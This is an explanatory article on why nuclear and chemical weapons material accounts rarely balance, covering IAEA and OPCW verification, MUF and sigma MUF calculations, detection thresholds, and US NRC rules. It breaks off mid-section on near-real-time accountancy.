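# Innocent accounting discrepancies in arms control verification

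## Why accounts of controlled material rarely balance

In arms control, an accounting discrepancy is a difference between the amount of a controlled material in a state's records and the amount that inspectors find. Such differences turn up wherever inspectors check plutonium, enriched uranium or chemical weapons, and they usually have nothing to do with cheating. Radioactive decay alone can produce one. Suppose a state stores 100 kg of plutonium, a tenth of which is the isotope plutonium-241. That isotope has a half-life of 14.35 years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), so after about 14 years some 5 kg of the plutonium has turned into another element, americium. If nobody has corrected the records for decay, inspectors will find about 5 kg less plutonium than the records show, even though none has been removed.

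Inspectors assume that 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, so they cannot dismiss a 5 kg gap in the accounts. A government that had secretly taken the plutonium for a weapon would leave the same gap. If the missing plutonium had instead decayed into americium, measuring the americium would reveal this.

### The two inspecting bodies

The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, checks nuclear material under a system it calls safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, every member state except the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promises not to build nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five powers have no such duty, though each has volunteered some of its civil plants for inspection. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens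 with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

Plant operators weigh and sample their own material, a national authority compiles and reports the results, and IAEA inspectors then test the reports. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the practice to financial accounting and stock control but warns that the differences are vast. The most important difference here is that a bank knows to the cent what it received yesterday, while a plant that received a tank of plutonium solution has only a measurement of what the tank contained.

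The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. States declared their stockpiles in order to destroy them, so the account is supposed to run down to zero. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, puts the declared total at 70,493 tonnes in the most dangerous category and 1,811 tonnes in the next, and counts 2,053 OPCW inspections of the destruction work. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical factories to check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its activities match it, according to UK government guidance (2016). A United Nations conference paper also describes challenge inspections at a member's request and investigations of alleged use.

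### Correct and complete

Both bodies start from a declaration, a state's formal statement of what it holds, makes, moves or has destroyed. For chemical weapons, the treaty requires a state to declare the total quantity of each chemical, the precise location of every store and a detailed inventory of each store, according to the copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

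Some declared figures are set by convention and could not be reproduced by weighing. A binary weapon holds two chemicals that form a nerve agent only when they mix. The treaty text in the OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires a state to declare the amount of agent that the key ingredient would yield if all of it were converted. Real reactions yield less, so an inspector who compared the declared tonnage with what the weapons would produce would find a shortfall created by the rules.

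Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is accurate, and complete, meaning that it lists everything it should. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors can go to the places on the list, compare the plant's records with the state's reports, and count, weigh and sample the material. To check completeness, they have to look for signs of things the state has not mentioned, in satellite images, in dust from surfaces, or in old production records that imply more output than the state has reported.

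For its first decades the IAEA did little to check whether states had declared all their nuclear material. Its booklet *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (IAEA 1985) explained that the agency had no power under its statute to search for clandestine activity and no procedure for checking whether a state's first inventory report was complete. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* describes a tacit assumption that the first report left nothing out. That assumption lasted until 1991. A 1995 IAEA paper attributes the change to the discoveries in Iraq, trouble verifying North Korea's inventory and a better experience in South Africa. In March 1995 the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises it, reaffirmed that safeguards must test both "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations" (quoted in IAEA 2013).

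The IAEA still distinguishes between checking the material a state has declared and establishing that the state has declared everything. Since 1997, states have been able to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In its conclusions for 2024, the agency found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for the material they had declared. The agency had not yet satisfied itself that those states' declarations were complete, but it was not accusing them of hiding anything.

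### Material that people measure and items that they count

How closely an account should be expected to balance depends on the physical form of the material. Safeguards inspectors use the term "bulk material" for loose material, such as plutonium solution in a tank, uranium powder or gas in a pipe. Nobody can count a solution, so the plant measures its volume, has a laboratory find the concentration of a sample, and multiplies the two. Each step adds some error. Items are separate units that can be identified individually, such as a fuel assembly (the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor) or a numbered drum.

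The IAEA's glossary treats fuel pellets as bulk material, even though they are solid and separate, when a plant handles large numbers of them without identifying each one. An inspector who cannot tell the pellets apart has to weigh them instead. Material also changes form as it moves through the industry. A spent fuel assembly arrives at a reprocessing plant as an item, with a number and a history. The plant then chops it up and dissolves it in acid, and from then on the material is accounted for by measurement.

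Chemical weapons involve both countable items and bulk material. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex requires a state to declare whether each agent is in munitions, submunitions or bulk containers. Inspectors can count artillery shells as they would count nuclear fuel assemblies, but the agent inside is a liquid, and its quantity is always an estimate. An exact count of shells may therefore accompany a rough figure for agent, and either can be disputed. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, are entirely countable items.

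According to the IAEA's glossary, the account for an area that handles only items should balance exactly, and any other result is a sign of a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that should be investigated. For an area that handles bulk material, a gap is expected. A plutonium plant that reported a perfect zero year after year would deserve a closer look than one whose figures varied slightly, because real measurements vary.

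### The gap and what counts as diversion

Much of the nuclear vocabulary for these gaps also fits other materials. An inspected site consists of one or more material balance areas, and the operator records everything that enters and leaves each one. The book inventory is the amount that should be in the area, calculated by taking the last full count, adding everything that has come in since and subtracting everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is the amount people find when they next count and measure. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory. American regulators call it the inventory difference, which is less misleading because "unaccounted for" suggests that something has gone missing.

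Often, no material is missing when the accounts don't balance. Material unaccounted for (MUF) can be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium. Even when MUF is positive, the error may lie in the last count, the record of a delivery or the new count. The glossary gives an example from transport, in which one site ships a drum of uranium oxide as 100 kg and the next measures 95 kg on arrival. The shipper-receiver difference is 5 kg, and until someone weighs the drum again, nobody knows whether uranium is missing or one of the scales was wrong.

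MUF also does not reveal plutonium that a state left out of its first report. The book inventory begins with that report, so the omitted plutonium never enters the books and its absence from the count causes no discrepancy. The accounts can therefore balance perfectly even if the state hid a second stock before they opened, so checking that a declaration is complete requires a separate method.

The accounts are meant to expose diversion. For states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, the IAEA's glossary defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, "or for purposes unknown". According to the 1985 booklet, this last phrase means the agency does not have to establish how a state used diverted material, or show that it went into a weapon. Without it, a state could admit that 10 kg of plutonium had left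 the plant, decline to say where it went, and challenge inspectors to prove it was used in a weapon.

The phrase means the agency does not have to prove a motive, but the agency still has to show that material was removed, and a positive MUF alone does not show that. For states that accept safeguards only on particular items or plants, the glossary omits the phrase and defines diversion as use for nuclear explosives or some other military purpose.

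### Innocent causes

Seven ordinary causes account for most of the innocent gaps that inspectors have to consider.

| Cause | What happens | Where the material is |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Scales, samples and instruments give values slightly off the true one | Where it should be; a figure is wrong |
| Hold-up | Powder or solution sticks in pipes, filters and gloveboxes | Still in the plant |
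| Waste | Operators discard residues whose content they can only estimate | In waste drums or discharges |
| Radioactive decay | Some isotopes turn into other elements | Gone, at a known rate |
| Leaks and accidents | Material escapes from vessels or pipework | In a sump, a cell floor or the ground |
| Clerical mistakes | Somebody miscopies a weight or enters a delivery twice | Where it should be |
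| Undocumented destruction | People destroy stock and keep no proof | Gone, with nothing to show for it |

Processes such as radioactive decay and hold-up produce a gap only when the records omit them or misstate their size. Decay is predictable, so a careful operator subtracts it as it happens and no gap appears. Hold-up, the material that remains inside process equipment, is harder to account for. The IAEA requires operators to declare it, but they mostly estimate it from models of the equipment, and these estimates are less certain than ordinary measurements. Some material plates onto the walls of fixed pipes and comes out only when workers dismantle the plant, perhaps decades after it went missing from the account.

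Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error scatters results on both sides of the true value, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Systematic error shifts every result in the same direction. If a badly calibrated instrument reads half a per cent high every time, repeating the measurement only makes the wrong result seem more certain. Over many accounting periods, systematic error can produce a steady apparent loss that looks much like slow, continuing theft.

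When statisticians calculate how much material unaccounted for (MUF) measurement error could produce, they leave out clerical mistakes such as miscopied figures, so one wrong digit can create an innocent gap far outside the expected range. The accounting codes do not always distinguish innocent losses from theft either. Reports to the IAEA use a single code, for "other loss", to cover both accidental loss and theft, so a reader has to look to the explanation behind the entry.

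Undocumented destruction is the hardest of the seven causes to resolve. Operators can scrape out hold-up and recalibrate a bad scale, but a state that burns or buries its stock without witnesses, as Iraq did with part of its chemical arsenal in 1991, destroys the best evidence that it complied.

### Accusing the honest and clearing the cheat

The 1985 booklet says that anomalies generally have entirely innocent causes, such as errors of recording or measurement, and that the agency follows up each one to avoid ignoring a real cause for alarm or raising a false alarm. It gives no count of cases to support the first claim, and it predates the discoveries in Iraq. The agency's aim is still right, though nobody can fully achieve it.

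Inspectors judging a gap in the accounts can make two kinds of error. A type I error is concluding that material is missing when none is, which throws suspicion on an honest state. A type II error is accepting the account when a state has diverted material. The probability of a type I error is called the false alarm probability, and the detection probability is one minus the probability of a type II error.

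With a given set of instruments, inspectors can reduce false alarms only by missing more diversions, and vice versa. Suppose measurement error alone gives a plant's MUF a standard deviation of 2 kg. If inspectors raise an alarm at any MUF above 4 kg, an honest plant will trigger it about 2 times in 100, and a state that removes 6 kg will escape detection about 16 times in 100. Raising the threshold to 6 kg cuts false alarms to roughly 1 in 700, but the state then escapes detection half the time. Better measurement can reduce both errors. If the standard deviation is halved to 1 kg and the threshold is set at 3 kg, each error occurs about 1 time in 700. Independent evidence, such as an unbroken seal or a camera recording, can also reduce both.

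Inspectors should not simply tolerate false alarms, even though a missed diversion can end in a bomb. According to the 1985 booklet, distrust between states can itself be a motive for acquiring nuclear weapons, and a verification system that regularly accused innocent states would produce distrust. Governments would also learn to discount its alarms.

The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as a typical false alarm probability. If inspectors test 1,000 material balances, one of which conceals a diversion they have a 90 per cent chance of detecting, the 999 honest balances will set off about ten alarms and the dishonest one will probably set off one. About ten alarms in eleven are then false, even though the test is a good one. The proportion would be lower if cheating were more common, but at any plausible rate an alarm would be a reason to go back to the plant, reweigh the drums and open the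 pipes, not proof of diversion.

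## How a nuclear material balance is calculated

Judging whether a gap deserves an alarm requires calculating how large it is and how large a gap the plant's instruments could have produced on their own. Both calculations depend on the boundaries of each material balance area, which the state and the IAEA agree on. Under the IAEA's accounting handbook, staff must be able to measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when they take stock, everything inside it. Inspectors call the places where staff make these measurements key measurement points.

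Most nuclear facilities form a single material balance area, but a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, may have several. Operators do not report ordinary movements within an area, so a gap in one large area doesn't show which part of the plant it came from. Smaller areas help locate the gap, but each extra boundary needs its own measurements, which add their own errors.

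### Inventories and reports

A material balance period runs from one physical inventory to the next. On the day of an inventory, the operator lists every batch in the area. A batch is any quantity that staff handle as a unit and describe with a single set of measurements, such as one fuel assembly or a tank of solution.

The state's initial report to the IAEA lists all the nuclear material in the country and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. After that, inventory change reports record changes to the stock, such as a shipment, an accidental loss or the plutonium that forms in a reactor. When the period ends, the state sends a physical inventory listing, which gives the contents of the area batch by batch, and a material balance report, which adds everything up and gives the resulting MUF. The balance report has a line for rounding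 because the sum of many rounded weights can differ slightly from the rounded total even when there is no real discrepancy.

### The formula and an example

The calculation itself is short:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

A full balance also includes other gains and losses, such as production in a reactor, decay and measured waste. Without these, a plant that starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg should hold 110 kg at the end. If it finds 107 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

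That is more than a third of the 8 kg that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Whether it means anything depends on how well the plant measured the four quantities. Suppose the measurement errors have standard deviations of 0.5 per cent for the opening inventory, 0.5 per cent for receipts, 0.3 per cent for shipments and 1 per cent for the closing inventory. In kilograms, these are 0.5, 5, 2.97 and 1.07. Adding them would give about 9.5 kg, but that would assume that all four errors push the balance the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians square them, add the squares and take the square root:

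sigma MUF = √(0.5² + 5² + 2.97² + 1.07²) ≈ 5.9 kg

The 3 kg gap is only half of sigma MUF. Even with no diversion, a plant with these instruments would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about six months out of ten. The result does not rule out diversion either, because if the operator had removed 8 kg, measurement error would still have brought MUF down to 3 kg or less about one time in five.

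Squaring gives the largest error most of the weight. Halving the error on receipts would reduce sigma MUF to 4.1 kg, while halving the error on the closing inventory would leave it at 5.9 kg.

The formula for sigma MUF also assumes that the four errors are independent, which is not true when one instrument measures two of the quantities. The errors can then partly cancel. If the same scale weighs the opening 100 kg and the closing 107 kg and reads 0.5 per cent high both times, it overstates them by 0.5 kg and 0.535 kg. The balance adds one and subtracts the other, so it is out by only 0.035 kg. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, includes a correction for this, which holds as long as nobody recalibrates the scale between the two inventories.

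Bookkeeping choices also affect the uncertainty in material unaccounted for (MUF). In a statistical manual for its inspectors, the IAEA (1982) describes a plant that turns about 240 tonnes of uranium powder into fuel pellets without changing the uranium's enrichment, the proportion of uranium-235. If the plant uses its supplier's enrichment figures throughout its accounts, the standard deviation of MUF for uranium-235 is 6.0 kg. If it records its own new measurements for the pellets instead, the standard deviation rises to 11.0 kg, because the errors in the enrichment figures for incoming and outgoing material no longer cancel. The manual therefore advises using the new measurements as a check and recording them in the accounts only if they show that the enrichment has changed.

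### Why more measurements may not help

As measurements accumulate, random errors partly cancel but systematic errors pile up. In practice, a systematic error usually lasts until staff recalibrate the instrument, and Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, models it that way in software for testing accounting systems. For n batches of equal size, each with a random error of standard deviation r and a shared systematic error of standard deviation s, the total has

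variance = n × r² + n² × s²

The IAEA's manual gives the example of a reprocessing plant that receives 40 batches of 10 kg of plutonium. For a single batch, the random error (0.109 kg) is more than twice the systematic error (0.044 kg). Over all 40, the random error grows to 0.69 kg and the systematic error to 1.76 kg. With the plant's product, waste and stock included, sigma MUF is 2.585 kg. Removing all random error would lower it only to about 2.35 kg.

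If the plant with the 3 kg gap has the same gap every month for twelve months, its MUF for the year is 36 kg. Each month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so the intermediate inventories cancel when the monthly balances are added, leaving only the first and last.

If each month's errors are independent of the last month's, sigma MUF for the year is about 20 kg. An honest plant would show a loss of 36 kg or more only about 4 times in 100, so inspectors would have good reason to ask questions. If instead the measurements of receipts carry one fixed error all year and those of shipments another, sigma MUF is about 70 kg, and an honest plant would show a loss at least that large about 30 times in 100. The loss is then still about half of sigma MUF after a year, as it was after a month, so inspectors have learned almost nothing from the extra measurements.

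Most plants would fall between the two. If staff recalibrated every three months, and each calibration introduced a new, independent error, sigma MUF for the year would be about 35 kg.

Calculating the balance more often may reveal a slow theft sooner, but it does not make detection over the whole year more likely. The statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, who helped the IAEA write its manual, showed that no combination of monthly balances is better than a single annual balance at detecting a loss spread over the year, unless inspectors know the pattern of the loss in advance. Dividing the plant into smaller areas does not help either. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but according to Sandia National Laboratories, later work found the same limits with systematic errors included.

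Frequent inventories make a sudden removal easier to detect. If someone takes 8 kg in a single month, the loss stands out more against that month's sigma MUF of 5.9 kg than against an annual sigma MUF of 20 or 70 kg. Frequent inventories also narrow down when material disappeared, and small areas narrow down where. A plant has to weigh these advantages against a lower chance of noticing a slow loss.

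### Checking the operator's figures

The calculation so far assumes that the operator reports its measurements honestly. A national regulator guarding against theft generally assumes the same. Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that international inspectors cannot, because a facility that diverts material may also alter its accounts. The easiest way to do this is to overstate the closing inventory by the amount removed, which returns MUF to what it would have been without the diversion.

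Inspectors therefore choose items at random, measure them again and compare each result with the operator's. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes two tests on these pairs of measurements. The first checks for a large difference on any single item, which would expose an operator who had emptied a few cans. The second checks the average difference, which would reveal that a little had been taken from every can.

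Inspectors also use the average to calculate the difference statistic, D. They sort the items into groups of similar material and, for each group, multiply the average of the operator's value minus their own by the number of items. They then add the results for the opening inventory and receipts and subtract those for shipments and the closing inventory, as in the material balance. D estimates how far errors or falsification in the operator's figures have shifted MUF. MUF − D is the balance corrected by the inspectors' measurements.

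Suppose the 107 kg of closing stock in the example is in 50 cans. Inspectors remeasure ten of them and find, on average, 0.2 kg less in each than the operator declared. If that average holds for all 50 cans, the operator has overstated the closing stock by 10 kg. The closing inventory enters the balance with a minus sign, so D is −10 kg and MUF − D is 3 − (−10) = 13 kg. The plant is therefore short of 13 kg by the inspectors' figures, instead of 3 kg.

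The correction depends on the accuracy of the inspectors' instruments. The operator's systematic errors are present in both MUF and D, so subtracting one from the other removes them but introduces the inspectors' systematic errors. D measures the disagreement between the operator's and the inspectors' instruments, so treating it as the operator's error assumes that the inspectors' measurements are unbiased. If an inspector's detector is badly calibrated, an honest operator could appear to have falsified data.

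Inspectors also measure fewer items than the operator does, often with portable detectors. The IAEA's manual gives the example of a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, where random error alone gives D a standard deviation of 1.8 kg of plutonium, compared with 0.67 kg for the operator's MUF. That much uncertainty could easily conceal a small falsification, so testing MUF − D makes cheating harder but does not rule it out.

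### Differences between sender and recipient

When one plant ships material to another, both plants measure it without any help from inspectors. Under the IAEA's reporting rules, the recipient first enters the sender's figure. If its own measurement differs, it reports the shipper-receiver difference as a separate change, dated to the day it established the new value. This keeps the difference out of the recipient's MUF, where it would be much harder to recognise.

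The statistical test is the same as for D, with the sender and recipient in place of the operator and inspector. The IAEA's manual gives the example of a delivery of 22 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, for which the sender's figures add up to about 960 kg of uranium-235. The recipient measured 1.6 kg more. Errors at the two ends gave the difference a standard deviation of 1.7 kg, so it was not unusual. But if a long run of deliveries all differed in the same direction, the cause could be a miscalibrated instrument at one end or regular losses on the way. Measuring the same cylinders at a third laboratory would help to tell which.

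### How accurate the measurements should be

All these tests need realistic figures for measurement error. If inspectors underestimate a plant's errors, an innocent discrepancy can look suspicious, and if they overestimate them, they can excuse a real loss. The current reference list of these figures is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

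The agency has more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, paired with the values that states declared for the same material. Its analysts use the differences to estimate the random and systematic errors of each method. Specialists from plants, laboratories and safeguards authorities then review the estimates and agree on what a typical plant laboratory or inspection should achieve in normal conditions. Where there is too little data, they add provisional values based on technical judgement. The values are goals and have no legal force. The agency used to revise them about every ten years, but *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes a change to continuous review, supported by a network of more than 100 experts.

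Using field data helps avoid underestimating measurement error. Burr and colleagues compare estimates of the random error in a method that measures enrichment from gamma rays. Calculations from the physics of the instrument gave about 1 per cent or less, while paired measurements of the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4 per cent.

The target values below are standard deviations, as percentages of the quantity measured.

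| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing an item of up to 20 kg on an electronic balance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Volume of solution in the main measuring tank of a new, large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Volume of solution in the main measuring tank of an older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Plutonium content of a highly radioactive sample, by mass spectrometry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
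| Plutonium oxide in a can, by counting neutrons | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, by counting neutrons | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Plutonium left in a glovebox, by counting neutrons | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

When experts met to prepare the 2010 edition, some objected to listing random and systematic errors separately, since laboratories normally quote a single uncertainty. Those who evaluate material balances insisted on keeping both, because the two grow at different rates when measurements are added together. The experts compromised by adding a column for the combined figure.

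A large plant can meet every measurement target and still have a lot of uncertainty in its material balance. For a tank of dissolved spent fuel at a new plant, the target values for volume, density, sampling and analysis combine to an uncertainty of about 0.48 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent assumed for receipts in the example. The systematic part alone is about 0.3 per cent. If the bias never changed, that would come to about 36 kg on 12,000 kg of plutonium a year, enough for more than four bombs.

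## How large a gap must be to count as an alarm

If a plant's instruments can be wrong by several bombs' worth of plutonium a year, gaps will regularly appear in its accounts, and inspectors cannot treat each one as a possible theft. They must decide in advance how large a gap should trigger an investigation, and know how large a theft could go unnoticed at that threshold.

The standard safeguards agreement gives little guidance on how large a gap must be to count as an alarm. Its stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it does not define "timely" or "significant".

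### The 1977 detection goals

The IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, to put numbers on these words. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group decided that four things needed a figure: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should notice its loss, the probability that they will, and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its figures in 1977. Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) gives the two probabilities as 90 to 95 per cent for detection and 5 per cent for false alarms.

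The group described its figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis. So a plant does not violate any rule if inspectors cannot meet the goals there.

The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, which allows for material that bomb-makers would lose in processing. It differs from a critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction. The detection times depend on how quickly a well-prepared state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times in the table below come from the IAEA's glossary, and the detection goals come from Cochran.

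| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

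Cochran, a critic from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objects that a month is longer than a prepared state would need. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month is also too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff must write a report, its Board must consider it, and the UN Security Council must act. His organisation also wanted to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. It estimates that a state with little technical skill could get a one-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled one from 1 kg. If these estimates are right, the accounting problem is much worse than the official goals imply.

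The IAEA no longer applies one set of goals everywhere. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, prescribed checks according to the type of plant and the material in it, on the assumption that any state might have hidden workshops ready to convert diverted material. In the early 2000s the agency began to write a separate plan for each state, and the criteria now apply mainly where no plan exists. For each plan, analysts work out how the state could obtain one significant quantity and set performance targets for detecting steps along each route. Where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, it can accept longer detection times and lighter checks.

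The targets make a large difference to the work. The glossary gives 20, 50 and 90 per cent as common levels of detection probability when inspectors choose items to check, and estimates the number of items as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items in store, D is the number a thief would have to empty, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, so that a state would have to empty four cans to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors would need to check 11 cans for a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one empty, 32 for a 50 per cent chance and 88 for a 90 per cent chance.

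### From a false alarm rate to a detectable loss

For loose material, the size of an alarm depends on sigma MUF, the spread that measurement error alone would produce. If nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for (MUF) varies around zero in a bell curve, and 5 per cent of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. A false alarm probability of 5 per cent therefore gives

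alarm level = 1.645 × sigma MUF

If someone has removed material, the whole curve moves up by the amount removed. For 95 per cent of it to lie above the alarm level, its centre has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × sigma MUF = 3.29 × sigma MUF

The example plant in the previous section had a sigma MUF of 5.93 kg before rounding. Its alarm level is about 9.8 kg and its reliably detectable loss is about 19.5 kg, more than two significant quantities. A measured loss of 12 kg would trigger an investigation, but a real loss of 12 kg would go undetected about a third of the time because measurement error would bring MUF below 9.8 kg. A real loss of 8 kg would go undetected about 62% of the time.

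Reducing false alarms raises the detectable loss less than one might expect. If the plant lowered its false alarm probability from 5 per cent to the now typical 1 per cent, it would have one-fifth as many false alarms. The alarm level would rise to 13.8 kg, and the reliably detectable loss would rise by about 20 per cent to 23.6 kg. In *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)* (Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh, 1972), the same change raises the detectable loss from 2 to 2.5 per cent of throughput, an increase the paper treats as modest.

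The chance of a false alarm also grows when inspectors repeat the test. If the monthly errors are independent, an honest plant that closes twelve balances a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one. Reducing that to 5 per cent for the whole year would require a 0.43 per cent chance each month, which would raise the example plant's monthly alarm level from 9.8 to 15.6 kg.

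Real plants also tend to lose a little material that nobody measures. Avenhaus and colleagues drew on more than 200 historical MUF values and found that the average was always slightly positive. Instrument bias should push the figure down as often as up, so they attributed the excess to process losses. They proposed testing a gap first against measurement error alone and then, if it was too large, against past MUF values. Inspectors would investigate further only if the gap failed both tests. This would spare honest plants some false alarms, but it could miss a state that had stolen a little every year from the start, because the past values would include the thefts.

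### Why large plants miss the goals

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 3.29 rule to Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which was to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He assumed one physical inventory a year and an uncertainty of 1 per cent in the material balance, then the international standard for reprocessing plants. The smallest loss that could be reliably detected was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the calculation.

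That figure implies that the plant would handle about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year with a sigma MUF of 75 kg, so the alarm would sound only at an apparent loss of about 123 kg or more. The test would be almost useless for detecting the removal of 8 kg over the year, because the alarm would sound about 6 times in 100, compared with 5 times in 100 if the state removed nothing.

The problem comes from the plant's size as much as from its instruments. With an uncertainty of 1 per cent, a reprocessing plant can meet the 8 kg goal only if it handles no more than about 243 kg of plutonium between inventories, an amount Rokkasho would handle in under two weeks. The IAEA's glossary still lists 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, though the figure dates from the 1970s and a modern plant can do better. Even if Rokkasho could close its annual balance to 0.3 per cent, the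 detectable loss would be about 74 kg, or nine significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent.

Even with monthly inventories, the smallest detectable loss in any one month would be about 20 kg under Miller's assumptions, and the plant would have to stop and clean out its equipment for each inventory.

For a time, the IAEA dealt with this by adopting a weaker target for such plants, the accountancy verification goal, based on what the available measurements could detect. Lyman notes that the term had disappeared by the time the agency issued its revised criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, although dropping the target did not improve the measurements. Lyman suggests that it could also have been a way to conceal how poorly conventional accounting performs at large plants.

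### Fixed and percentage tolerances

A tolerance can be a fixed weight or a share of the material that a plant handles. A fixed weight reflects the danger, because 8 kg of plutonium is equally useful to a bomb-maker whether it comes from a huge factory or a laboratory. A percentage allows for measurement error, which grows with the amount measured. By Miller's figures, an alarm set at 8 kg would go off at Rokkasho in nearly half of all years in which no plutonium was diverted, while with a tolerance of 1 per cent, an annual loss of 75 kg would not trigger an alarm.

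The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's civil nuclear plants, combines the two. Its rules are in Part 74 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The strictest apply to sites with at least five "formula kilograms" of weapon-usable material, except reactors and reprocessing plants. Each kilogram of plutonium counts as 2.5 formula kilograms, so the threshold is 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity.

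eCFR's *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material* (as of 13 August 2026) requires a plant to take a physical inventory at least every six months. Within 45 days the plant must calculate the inventory difference, the American term for MUF, and its standard error, which corresponds to sigma MUF. The standard error must be below 0.1 per cent of the "active inventory", which is the sum of the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock, excluding any measurement that appears more than once. The plant must investigate any inventory difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount, which is 200 g for plutonium or 300 g for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It must then compare the difference with its past results, much as Avenhaus and colleagues proposed, and report the difference to the commission if it is still unusual.

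The 200 g minimum saves small plants from investigating trivial gaps. If a plant's standard error is at the 0.1 per cent limit, the minimum matters only when the active inventory is below about 67 kg. In larger plants, the standard error determines the threshold. The example plant's active inventory is 2,197 kg, so the American rule would allow it a standard error of about 2.2 kg, well below its actual 5.9 kg. Even if it met that limit, it would not have to investigate until the difference reached 6.6 kg, and it could reliably detect only losses of about 10 kg or more, five times the 2 kg that the commission wants to protect.

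The commission therefore requires plants to monitor each stage of the process in addition to the half-yearly count. The statistical test they use must have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms, within three working days for the material that is easiest to use in a weapon and within seven calendar days for the rest. Plants must also look for trends in the results that could indicate a series of smaller losses.

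The limits are looser for less dangerous material. According to a copy of the rules on the legal website FindLaw, a plant with moderate quantities must report any standard error above 0.125 per cent of active inventory. For low-enriched uranium, the same rules require twice the standard error to stay below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25 per cent of active inventory, whichever is greater. The 9 kg limit applies until the active inventory reaches 3,600 kg of uranium-235.

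### Frequent balances and running totals

Near-real-time accountancy lets reprocessing plants close their balances more often, every few days or weeks, because operators measure or estimate the material inside tanks and columns while the plant runs. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing*, modelled such a system for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and concluded that it would need few measurements beyond those already planned.

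They then calculated the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss of plutonium, spread over different lengths of time, from a single balance with a 5 per cent false alarm probability.

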